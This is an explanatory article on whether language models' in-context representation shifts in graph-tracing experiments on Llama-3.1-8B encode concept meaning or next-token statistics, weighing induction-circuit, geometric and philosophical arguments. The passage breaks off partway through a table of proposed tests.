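# Do In-Context Representation Shifts in Language Models Encode Concept Meaning or Next-Token Statistics?

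## What does it mean for a model's representations to shift with context?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, it repeatedly computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each word. The vector for a word at one stage of the computation and one place in the text is the model's representation of that word there. The same word gets different vectors in different texts. More surprisingly, researchers reported in 2025 that over the course of one long prompt, the vectors for ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" can move until their arrangement matches a pattern that exists only in that prompt. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this movement, and their disagreement depends on how these networks pass information from one word to another.

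### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it uses to turn input into output, so that it assigns more probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as a running sum. Each token starts with an embedding, a vector that depends only on the token. Each layer in turn computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the open-weights Meta model used in most experiments on this question,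 the stream is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities.

A layer has two parts. One, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. The other consists of attention heads, and these move information between positions; Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each layer, 1,024 in all. At a position $i$, a head computes a "query" from the vector there, and a "key" from the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

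$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are trained weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that this formula separates two matters. The attention weights settle which positions the information comes from, and the matrices settle what information moves.

"Bird" enters the network with the same embedding every time. In "apple bird" and "milk bird", however, the attention heads add different vectors at the position of "bird" because a different token precedes it. All later layers work on the altered sum, so the same word ends up with different vectors in different contexts. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could only learn which token tends to follow the current one, whatever came earlier. The claim that representations shift with context is therefore close to trivial, and the claims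 worth arguing about concern the pattern that many words' shifts form together.

### Learning without a change of weights

When a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will often supply the French. The prompt changes what the model does without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note that researchers use the term both for success at tasks like this and, more broadly, for the fact that models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. They use the broader sense and measure it as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In every model they trained with more than one layer, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters, loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th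 token. This means the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, as a geometric average.

In-context learning differs from in-weights learning, where training has stored the answer in the network. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reports that the two compete in a minimal attention-only network trained on a simplified classification task. The experiments with "apple" and "bird" involve in-context learning, because the researchers arranged the words at random and the model could not have learned the arrangement during training.

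### Distances and principal components

Here, the geometry of a set of representations means the distances between them. The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. People can't visualize 4,096 dimensions, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the number of dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

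A three-dimensional toy example shows the procedure. The four vectors below average to zero in each coordinate, so we can skip the usual first step of subtracting the mean.

| Word | Vector | Position on 1st component | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (2, 1, 1) | 2.12 | 1 | 0.71 |
| bird | (1, 2, −1) | 2.12 | −1 | −0.71 |
| sand | (−1, −2, −1) | −2.12 | −1 | 0.71 |
| milk | (−2, −1, 1) | −2.12 | 1 | −0.71 |

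The squares of all twelve coordinates add up to 24, which is the total variation. The first two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so the first component runs along their diagonal, (1, 1, 0). The squares of the words' positions along it add up to 18, or 75 per cent of the total. The second component is the third coordinate, which accounts for 4 (17 per cent), and the other diagonal, (1, −1, 0), accounts for the remaining 2 (8 per cent). A plot of the first two components keeps 92 per cent of the variance and places apple, bird, sand and milk at the corners of a rectangle. It distorts distances slightly, since apple and bird are 2.45 apart in the full space but 2 apart on the plot.

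The loss can be far greater with real activations. Sixteen vectors can vary in up to fifteen independent directions around their mean. If they vary equally in all fifteen, any two-dimensional plot shows only two fifteenths of the variance, about 13 per cent, and a tidy shape on the plot is no evidence about the other 87 per cent. PCA also forces its components to be perpendicular. If a model stored two properties along directions 45 degrees apart, PCA would still return perpendicular axes, and at least one of them would blend the two properties. Large variance along a direction also doesn't show that later layers use it.

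Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), whose plots in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* started the present debate, acknowledge that PCA has pitfalls and support their plots with other measures. In their experiment with the days of the week, the pattern from the prompt appeared only in the third and fourth components, so a plot of the first two would have missed it. Each point in their plots is the average of one word's vectors over a recent window of the prompt (a class-mean representation), so averaging removes any differences between single occurrences of the word before PCA is applied.

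### The induction circuit

Much of the argument over these pictures involves induction circuits, which researchers had described years earlier. An induction circuit raises the probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. Two kinds of attention head, in different layers, each do part of this computation. For example, given the prompt "apple bird milk sand apple", the circuit raises the probability that the sixth token is "bird".

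The previous-token head is in an earlier layer. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there into the current position's vector. It adds information about "apple" to the vector for "bird" at position 2, and information about "bird" to the vector for "milk" at position 3. The vector at position 2 now encodes both the token "bird" and the fact that "apple" preceded it.

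The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, "apple". Its keys come from the traces left by the previous-token head and depend hardly at all on the tokens themselves. The query therefore matches position 2, where the trace is "apple", rather than position 1, where the token is "apple". The head attends to position 2 and copies "bird" from there into the stream at position 5, and the unembedding turns this into a higher probability for "bird".

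A single attention head cannot do this alone. Its attention weight between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and the vector for "bird" contains no information about "apple" until an earlier layer adds it. One-layer transformers therefore form no induction heads and show little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues tested this connection by changing the architecture so that each key could mix with the key of the preceding token. With that one change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked.

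### How researchers find the heads

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that have never appeared together in any text, so researchers can easily test for the heads by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeating it. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help with random tokens, so a head that attends to the right place must be using the repetition.

Olsson and colleagues require two properties of an induction head. For "prefix matching", they repeat 25 random tokens four times and average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. For "copying", they test whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. They identify previous-token heads by the average attention from each position to the one before it on ordinary text. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction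 circuits*, uses a close variant of the prefix-matching test on Llama-3.1-8B. The test sequence is 32 random tokens given twice, and the induction score is the average attention from each position $i$ in the second half to position $i-31$, the token after the earlier occurrence. Arditi ranks all 1,024 heads by this score and again by attention to the previous token, but does not apply the copying test. Both scores are continuous, so any list of a model's induction heads depends on the chosen cut-off.

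In two-layer attention-only models, the two-head account describes the previous-token head almost completely but misses some of what the induction head does. Adam Scherlis of the research group Redwood Research reports a direct test of this in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues. He and his colleagues replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the head this restored. Exact previous-token attention restored 99 per cent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule of exact matching restored about 65 per cent, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points.

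Some of that extra is a less literal form of copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scores 0.85 on prefix matching with random tokens and also helps translate between English, French and German. When translating, it attends to the word in the earlier language whose meaning should come next. They suggest that such heads match A with anything similar to A. This makes recalling word pairs harder to separate from handling meanings, which matters when experimenters delete "induction heads" and draw conclusions about copying.

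Later work also found that several previous-token heads can feed several induction heads, rather than one feeding one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to label images from examples in the prompt. The model formed several induction heads whose effects added up, and three previous-token heads fed them in a many-to-many pattern. Deleting the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others made up for it, and deleting any other single induction head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and several of the others also did well alone. An ablation, which removes a component to see what depends on it, can therefore miss a head's contribution when other heads do the same job.

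The broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size, has been challenged more. Their causal evidence covers only small models; they ran no ablations on large ones and rated the evidence there as mainly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, and concludes that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. The two sets overlap little, although function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied five naturalistic tasks in Google's Gemma-2 2B and traced a two-step process. Lower layers build a representation of each example using information from earlier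 ones, and higher layers combine these representations to identify the task. These findings don't cast doubt on the induction circuit as a way of recalling which token followed which. They do mean that a high induction score can't establish how much a given task depends on a head. Experimenters have to test this for each task, usually by comparing the effect of deleting the induction heads with the effect of deleting the same number of random heads.

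### Two explanations of one rearrangement

The dispute is about an experiment in which Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words generated by a random walk on a hidden graph, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model's vectors for the words came to be arranged in the shape of the graph. Arditi reproduced the effect, and Lepori and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, report that representations generally match such a graph more closely as the prompt grows longer. On the semantic account, the model has learned meanings that the words have only in this prompt, namely their places in the graph, and uses the resulting arrangement to predict the next word. On the statistical account, the model predicts by recalling which word followed which, and the arrangement is a by-product of storing and predicting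 those transitions.

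## What did the graph tracing experiments find?

In the task Park and colleagues call graph tracing, the model must predict the next word in a sequence generated from a hidden graph. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and each node here is assigned one word. *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (Park, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, presented the group's early results on structures such as grids and rings.

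### The graphs and the prompts

The main experiment uses 16 words on a 4×4 grid. The table swaps the rows and columns of the original diagram, which leaves every word with the same neighbours:

| apple | house | box | rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | milk | sand | math |
| car | plane | sun | code |
| egg | opera | mango | phone |

The 24 edges join horizontal and vertical neighbours but not diagonal ones. A random walk starts at a word and keeps moving to a neighbour picked at random. The prompt is the list of words visited, for example "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera". Arditi's replication, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reports that each of the 16 words is exactly one token for Llama-3.1-8B if every word, including the first, has a space before it.

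The ring has ten words: apple, banana, carrot, fig, grape, lettuce, onion, orange, pear and tomato. They all name fruit or vegetables, so they are more closely related than the words on the grid. Park and colleagues generate the sequence by repeatedly drawing a random pair of neighbours, so it jumps around the ring instead of following a walk. The third graph is a hexagonal lattice of 30 words, each with at most three neighbours.

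The paper prints the ring experiment's pairs as "(apple, banana), (orange, onion)" in a diagram but never gives the literal prompt, which may or may not have included the brackets and commas. The format matters because the statistical account depends on attention heads that copy from the preceding position. If the prompt contained only words, the second word of each pair directly followed a neighbour. The first word followed the last word of an unrelated pair, which would be a neighbour only one time in five. If a comma separated the two words, a previous-token head at the second word would attend to the comma, although the comma's vector could carry information about the word before it. A replication would need to try both formats.

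### From activations to a map

Park and colleagues map the words by averaging each word's vectors at one layer over the 50 most recent positions. A single 50-word window is too short for this. In the long run, a word's share of a random walk is proportional to its number of neighbours, so on the 16-word grid each of the four inner words fills 8.3 per cent of the positions and each corner word 4.2 per cent. A corner word appears about twice in 50 positions and is sometimes missing. Park and colleagues therefore run a batch with one prompt starting on each word, which gives 16 windows and about 33 occurrences of each corner word.

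The blogger jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, objected that this procedure averages a different number of vectors for each word, and used each word's last four occurrences instead. Arditi averaged over the last 200 positions. Both recovered the grid from Llama-3.1-8B, so the result does not depend on the 50-word window.

The grid takes shape gradually. Park and colleagues show maps after 200, 400 and 1,400 words, and by 1,400 the averages from layer 26 form a recognisable 4×4 grid on the first two principal components. Words are spread out in the middle of the grid and crowded together around the edge. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting the inner words most, and conclude that the arrangement reflects how often a word appears as well as where it sits in the graph.

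Depth in the network matters as much as length of context. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring, and the separation is clearer after 400 words of context than after 100. So, at least for these words, the ring structure replaces the pretrained similarity only in the later layers. The days of the week, which have a much stronger order of their own, kept their usual arrangement in the first two components.

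### Rule-following accuracy

A map of the words doesn't show how well the model predicts, so Park and colleagues also add up the probability the model gives to all valid next words. This sum is its rule-following accuracy. Suppose the graph is a line, apple–car–bird–water, and the current word is "car". The valid next words are its neighbors, "apple" and "bird". If the model gives "apple" 0.35, "bird" 0.40, "water" 0.05 and everything else 0.20, its accuracy at that position is 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75.

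The accuracy measure does not penalise a model for favouring one valid neighbour over the others. A model that put all its probability on "apple" would score 1, even though the walk moves to "bird" half the time. High accuracy therefore means that the model puts most of its probability on valid neighbours, though it may leave some of them out.

The average word on the 4×4 grid has three neighbours, so a model that guessed evenly among the 16 words would score 3/16, or 18.8 per cent, which jackransome uses as the chance baseline. Weighting the words by how often the walk visits them raises this to 19.8 per cent. In Arditi's replication, Llama-3.1-8B reached about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 words.

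On the ring, the measure is meaningful only after the first word of a pair. After the second word, any of the ten words can come next, so a model that had learned the whole ring should give that word's two neighbours a combined probability of 20 per cent.

### Dirichlet energy

To put a number on the geometry, Park and colleagues use Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 .$$

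Here $h_i$ is the averaged vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors.

This example uses the same four-word line and gives each word a position on a single axis. The table counts each edge once, while the formula counts it in both directions, so the table's totals are half the formula's, but the comparison is unaffected.

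| Arrangement | apple | car | bird | water | Energy | Divided by the sum over all pairs | Standardised energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In graph order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 0.70 | 11.2 |
| Scrambled, at a quarter of the size | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 11.2 |
| All in one place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The last two rows show the weakness of the raw measure. Energy reaches its minimum of zero when every word has the same vector, which encodes nothing about the graph. A wrong arrangement can also have lower energy than the right one just because it is smaller. Standardising fixes this by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives every arrangement the same overall spread. A collapsed arrangement can't be standardised because its standard deviation is zero. *Language Models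 Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori and colleagues, divides the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, neighbours or not, which also cancels out size.

Park and colleagues argue that the words' representations did not collapse to a point, because the energy never reaches zero, the words occupy distinct places on the maps, and the model predicts well. They also repeated the analysis with standardised vectors and describe the curves as similar in shape but noisier, especially for rings.

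That check rules out total collapse, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in energy reflects the graph. For Llama-3.1-8B on the grid, the plotted energies range from about 0.01 to 0.05 before standardising and from about 0.09 to 0.13 after. Energy could therefore fall by up to about 80% before standardising, but by at most about a third after. Some of the larger drop may come from all the vectors moving closer together, though standardising also amplifies noise and could hide a real effect.

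The main curves are labeled "normalized" without a definition. The divisor cannot be the all-pairs sum, because that ratio cannot fall below about 0.037 on a 4×4 grid. Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the curves in the two papers but not their values.

### Energy falls before accuracy rises

On all three graphs, Park and colleagues find that energy reaches its lowest point shortly before accuracy starts to climb steeply. They conclude that the model learns the correct structure before it can make valid predictions, and that reorganising its representations "allows the model to perform well" on the task. Arditi takes this to mean that the model first rearranges its representations and then uses them to predict, and disputes that claim.

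The curves show only that the geometry emerges before the predictions improve. We'd expect that order if the geometry produced the predictions, but also if the model derived both from the same transitions and needed fewer of them for the geometry. A word's vector can pick up some information about its neighbour the first time the two appear together, whereas the model can recall what followed a word only when that word appears again.

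The way the researchers computed the two measures could also create a gap between them. They computed the energy from averages pooled across the batch. After ten words of context on the grid, those averages draw on 160 positions from 16 walks, while each prediction draws only on the ten words in its own prompt. The pooled averages can therefore reflect most of the graph before any single prompt has revealed much of it. Computing the energy separately for each prompt would show how much of the lead remains, but the result would be noisy because each average would include so few words.

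The maps and the energy curves also seem to change at different times. On the 16-word grid, the fitted turning point in accuracy comes at about the 26th example. If the energy reaches its minimum before that, it does so within a few dozen words, while the visible grid is still forming at 200 and 400 words. Arditi notes that a simple copying account has yet to explain why the grid appears so late. The delay is equally hard to reconcile with the view that the model has already learned the structure when accuracy begins to rise.

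Park and colleagues tested causation more directly by shifting vectors along the principal components, which changed the model's predictions. The timing argument does not depend on that test and is much weaker evidence.

### The breakpoint and the percolation hypothesis

Accuracy rises slowly at first, then much faster. Park and colleagues located the turning point by fitting two straight lines to the accuracy curve, with context length on a logarithmic axis. They repeated this on grids of 16 to 361 words, rings of 10 to 1,000 words and several hexagonal lattices. The turning point comes later on larger graphs. For grids and hexagonal lattices it follows a power law, so each doubling of the graph's size multiplies the turning point by the same factor. The paper gives size both as the side length of the grid and as the number of nodes. The power law holds for either, but with a different exponent,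 because the number of nodes is the square of the side length.

Their tentative explanation comes from percolation theory. Bond percolation starts with unconnected nodes and adds edges at random. The nodes first form small, separate clusters, but past a critical density of edges, a single cluster suddenly includes a large share of them. On this hypothesis, the model collects edges as it reads, and its accuracy rises sharply when those edges connect into one large cluster.

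Dirichlet energy connects the known edges to the maps. While those edges form separate pieces, giving every word in a piece the same vector makes the energy zero. The lowest-energy arrangement then shows which piece each word belongs to, but not how the words are laid out within it. Minimising the energy spreads the words out in the shape of the graph only once the pieces join.

The paper calls the analogy loose. Its graphs are small, and it says that a proper test of the scaling would need sizes at least two orders of magnitude apart. The prompts raise another difficulty because they are random walks. A random walk never jumps, so the edges it has traced always form a single connected piece. On a grid there are therefore no separate clusters to merge, unless the model fails to register some of the steps in the prompt.

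The ring prompts supply edges independently, as percolation requires, and the ring sizes span the two orders of magnitude. But a ring breaks into separate arcs as soon as two edges are missing, so a very large ring has no dominant component until the model has seen nearly every edge. On the ten-word ring, the fitted turning point comes at about the 13th example. If each example is one pair, the model has by then seen seven or eight of the ten edges on average, and these usually still form two or three separate arcs. Ten words are too few to be conclusive, but nothing in this case suggests that the arcs merge at the turning point.

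It is also unclear how sharp the change is. Fitting two lines to any curve that bends will produce a turning point, and a logarithmic axis makes steady growth look sudden. A quantity that rises by one percentage point per word gains 9 points between the 1st and 10th words, then 90 points between the 10th and 100th, an equally wide stretch of the axis. Park and colleagues call the change abrupt and even discontinuous in some captions, but in the main text they describe a change of slope, which is the better-supported claim.

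A later turning point on larger graphs does not favour the semantic account either. Each word recurs less often on a larger graph, so a model that only recalled earlier transitions would also need more context. On the 16-word grid, an inner word recurs every 12 steps on average and a corner word every 24, so by the 26th word the walk has typically begun to revisit many of the words. The authors did, however, compare the accuracy curves with a simple copying baseline and rejected it because the curves did not match.

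### Other models and other graphs

Park and colleagues found similar maps and curves in Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They report that in every model and on every graph, the energy reached its minimum before accuracy began to improve. They plotted the ring from a different layer in each of these four models, and in Llama-3.2-1B it appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two. Choosing the layer and components after seeing the plots makes a ring easier to find, so these maps are weaker evidence than they would be if the researchers had fixed both choices in advance.

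Lepori and colleagues extended the result to three Gemma-3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and to OLMo-2-13B. They used grids and straight lines of 16 and 25 words, with many random assignments of words to places. For the lines, they drew random neighbouring pairs, as in the ring experiments, and averaged over the last 50 pairs.

They also added a second measure, distance correlation, which for every pair of words compares the distance between their vectors with the number of steps between them on the graph. Energy compares only neighbours, so it can be low even when distant parts of the graph are in the wrong places, an error that distance correlation detects.

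The match with the graph did not always improve steadily with context. In Gemma-3-4B on the 25-word grid, the geometry developed in a less orderly way, although distance correlation still rose. In OLMo-2-13B on the 16-word line, the geometry appeared quickly and then collapsed much later in the same prompt. Park and colleagues had proposed, as a general hypothesis, that energy falls steadily as context grows, and the OLMo result is a counterexample to the simplest form of that hypothesis. jackransome tried several new graph shapes on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model learned to predict neighbours on them too. One of the maps looked like a flat projection of a three-dimensional arrangement.

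### What the authors measured and what they inferred

Park and colleagues measured the distances between averaged vectors and the probability the model gave to valid neighbours. From these they inferred that language models can rearrange their representations to reflect meanings "specified entirely in-context". The inference relies on a view they take from philosophy and cognitive science, that a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. On this view, being next to "bird" and "house" is part of what "apple" means in the prompt, so representations that reflect which words are neighbours also reflect what those words mean. Someone who rejects this view can accept every measurement and still deny that the model has learned what anything means.

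Park and colleagues also point to a parallel with people. In Garvert and colleagues (2017) and later studies, participants saw random walks over graphs whose nodes were pictures or other visual items. As Park and colleagues describe it, brain scans then showed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, regions involved in memory and navigation. The resemblance makes the language-model result less strange, but it doesn't favour one explanation over the other. The participants also saw neighbouring items one after another, so the maps in their brains could likewise reflect either learned structure or the mixing of successive items.

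## What would count as meaning, and what as next-token statistics?

Park and colleagues take their view of meaning from conceptual role semantics, citing the philosophers Gilbert Harman (1982) and Ned Block (1998). On this theory, a representation needs more than the right neighbours to have a meaning, and experimenters can check a language model for some of the requirements.

### Meaning as role

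*Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998) defines the meaning of a representation as its role in an agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. One argument for this is that many terms can't be defined outside a circle of related terms. For example, physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them. The role includes what a representation would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. It excludes effects unrelated to content, such as the possible benefit of a happy thought to someone's immune system.

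Some words, such as "um" and "abracadabra", have a use but no meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains that defenders of the theory therefore restrict the relevant use to inference. On this view, to understand "brother" is to be ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, also includes the practical reasoning that leads to action. He distinguishes using symbols to calculate, as in adding up a column of figures, from using them to tell someone the total, and he treats calculation as the basic use.

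Park and colleagues need a theory of this kind because the words on the grid stand for nothing outside the prompt. If a word's meaning were only what it refers to in the world, a random walk could not give "apple" a new meaning. A word's role, however, can change within a single prompt. In their example, a text announces a new product called "strawberry", after which a model should stop treating the word as the name of a fruit.

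Harman's version fits their experiment less well than one would expect from the citation, since he insists that roles include relations to things in the world. Block describes a two-factor alternative, in which role accounts for the internal part of meaning and reference for the rest. Graph tracing can provide evidence only about the internal part.

The theory also gives a reason to look inside the model. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that conceptual role consists of relations between internal states. If so, we can tell what a model's words mean only from those relations, not from its architecture, training data or training objective. They connect this idea to older work in cognitive science, including Roger Shepard's studies of the geometry of psychological space and later comparisons of brain activity by representational similarity.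 Park and colleagues' maps apply the same idea to a prompt.

### Where role and statistics coincide

A product called "strawberry" would have a price and a manufacturer, and it might not be edible. Someone who had learned the new meaning could answer questions about all of this. "Apple" on the grid has a single kind of role, which is that "bird" or "house" may come next. If word $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, the chance that the walk moves from it to word $j$ is

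$$P_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{d_i},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is again 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Replacing every non-zero entry of $P$ with 1 gives back $A$. The transition probabilities and the graph therefore contain the same information. One researcher can say that the vectors encode the words' roles, another that they encode transition statistics, and both can point to the same vectors.

The overlap is not quite complete, because early in a prompt many of the 48 transitions that a walk on the 4×4 grid can make have not occurred. Someone who realised that the words lie on a grid could infer facts that a list of the observed pairs doesn't contain. For example, they could infer from "apple bird" that "apple" may also follow "bird", or work out that "phone" is six steps from "apple".

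Defenders of the semantic account can accept the overlap and keep their view. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, holds that a term's meaning is its syntactic role, that is, its relations to the other parts of the pattern it belongs to. On that view, showing that the vectors reflect transition statistics explains how the model stores the meaning, not that the meaning is missing. Similarly, on Block's account, a few basic inferences, such as the one from "p and q" to "p", could specify the meaning of "and".

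The best reply is that one word following another is not an inference. A model can predict "bird" after "apple" without drawing any conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that responding differently to different conditions cannot be enough for understanding, since a thermostat does that too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to inferential and compositional relations, and calls it debatable whether similarity between vectors is enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the theory applies to language models at all, because their processing does not resemble what the theory describes.

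Another problem is error, which Block lists among the objections to conceptual role semantics in general. Even late in a long prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gives some probability to words that are not valid neighbours. Anyone who equates the model's statistics with the words' meanings needs some way to classify these predictions as mistakes, even though they are part of those statistics.

In conceptual role semantics, a state's role consists of what it does and would do. If no later computation uses the arrangement of the vectors, the arrangement has no role, however closely it matches the graph. Conversely, a model that reliably predicted neighbours by copying would have much the same dispositions as one that used a map, and on some versions of the theory only those dispositions matter. The semantic account therefore requires separate evidence that the words have new roles and that the geometry gives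 them those roles.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions, and that conceptual roles cannot supply the missing meaning. If they are right, "semantics" is the wrong word for what Park and colleagues found, though whether the model uses the map would still be an open question.

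### Three claims in the statistical account

The statistical account can involve three claims, any of which could be true while the other two are false. The copying claim is that a model can reach the observed accuracy just by recalling earlier word pairs. The mixing claim is that the geometry arises because previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to the current word's vector. The next-word claim is that a word's vector encodes the words the model is about to predict. Arditi argues for copying and mixing.

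Copying requires some mixing, since an induction head relies on a trace of the preceding word. But that trace need not produce a grid, because the model could store it in coordinates separate from those that hold the word itself. "Apple" would then carry traces of "bird" and "house", while "bird" would carry traces of "apple", "milk" and "car". These two sets have no word in common, so the traces would not bring "apple" and "bird" closer together. The same is true of every pair of neighbours on a square grid.

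The copying claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that copying would be enough to produce the accuracy, which doesn't establish that the model copies or that it does nothing else. In the abstract on the conference website, Arditi makes the stronger claim that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, which requires evidence from the model itself.

Mixing could produce the map even if the model did not predict by copying. Previous-token heads might arrange the vectors in a grid, and later layers might use that grid to find the valid next words. Arditi would then be right about how the geometry arises, and Park and colleagues about how the model uses it. Calling the geometry a by-product therefore requires separate evidence that the model's predictions don't depend on it.

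The next-word claim could hold alone if the model worked out the whole grid from part of a walk, including pairs it had never seen. By layer 26 of 32, the vector for "apple" might already point partly towards the output directions for "bird" and "house", and so encode next-word predictions that came from neither copying nor mixing.

Random walks make the mixing and next-word claims hard to tell apart. On a long walk, each neighbour of "apple" comes before it about as often as after it, so averaging over the previous words gives nearly the same mixture as averaging over the next words. A graph with one-way edges could distinguish the two claims. Suppose "milk" and "sand" followed the same words, but "milk" always led to "car" and "sand" always led to "egg". Mixing in the previous words would then add the same thing to both vectors, while encoding the next word would add something different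 to each.

The semantic and statistical accounts could both be partly right. Kowalyshyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Belief or Circuitry?* that their findings best fit a model that infers structure and runs induction circuits in parallel.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

Researchers call information decodable if a simple function of the activations, usually a linear one, can recover it. This is a very weak condition for sixteen averaged vectors in 4,096 dimensions. As long as no vector is a weighted sum of the others, we can find a linear function that maps them to any sixteen positions we choose, including a scrambled grid. A PCA map is better evidence because PCA is computed without using the graph, so it can't be fitted to the true grid.

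*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a stricter standard. It divides a network into a function $f_1$ from the input to internal activations and a function $f_2$ from those activations to the output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function can map them to a simplified description of whatever produced the input. Accurate output is not enough, because a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

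To rule out trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could have recovered it from the input. They warn that counts of which words occur together contain rough linear maps of many concepts. In graph tracing, the counts of adjacent words contain the whole graph once the walk has crossed every edge. Whether the model's map of the graph is "learned" therefore depends on whether counting adjacent pairs is a comparably simple function.

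A world model is "emergent", in their sense, if no simple function recovers it from the output either. The grid does not clearly meet this condition. Suppose we average the grid positions of the model's predicted next words, weighting each by its probability. If the predictions are perfect, the four neighbours of "milk" average to the position of "milk" itself, and the two neighbours of "apple" average to a point half a row and half a column away from "apple". The output thus contains a slightly squashed copy of the grid, so it would be surprising if the late layers contained no trace of one.

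Their remaining condition is a causal one, that changing the world model must change some aspect of the output in the way the world model implies. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value. A decodable map can fail this test if it is in a part of the activations that $f_2$ doesn't use.

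Lepori and colleagues draw the same distinction for in-context representations. They call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it does not, even when a probe can decode it. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. These terms are relative to a context, so the same map could be deployable for continuing a random walk and inert for answering a question about the grid. Such a map would resemble what Li and colleagues call a local world model, which works only for some inputs. They speculate that local models may be the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. A failure to transfer would therefore be evidence against flexible use, but it would not show that the map is just a lookup table.

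### Four tests

Both accounts are consistent with good maps and accurate predictions, so the four tests below rely on other differences between them. The statistical column is based on the assumption that the model only recalls observed pairs and does not use the geometry.

| Test | Semantic account predicts | Statistical account predicts | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal use: move the vectors for "apple" to the place of "phone" on the map and leave the rest of each vector alone | The model predicts the neighbours of "phone" | The model still predicts "bird" and "house" | Accuracy falls but the neighbours of "phone" gain nothing, or the edit also changes a next-word prediction stored in the vector |
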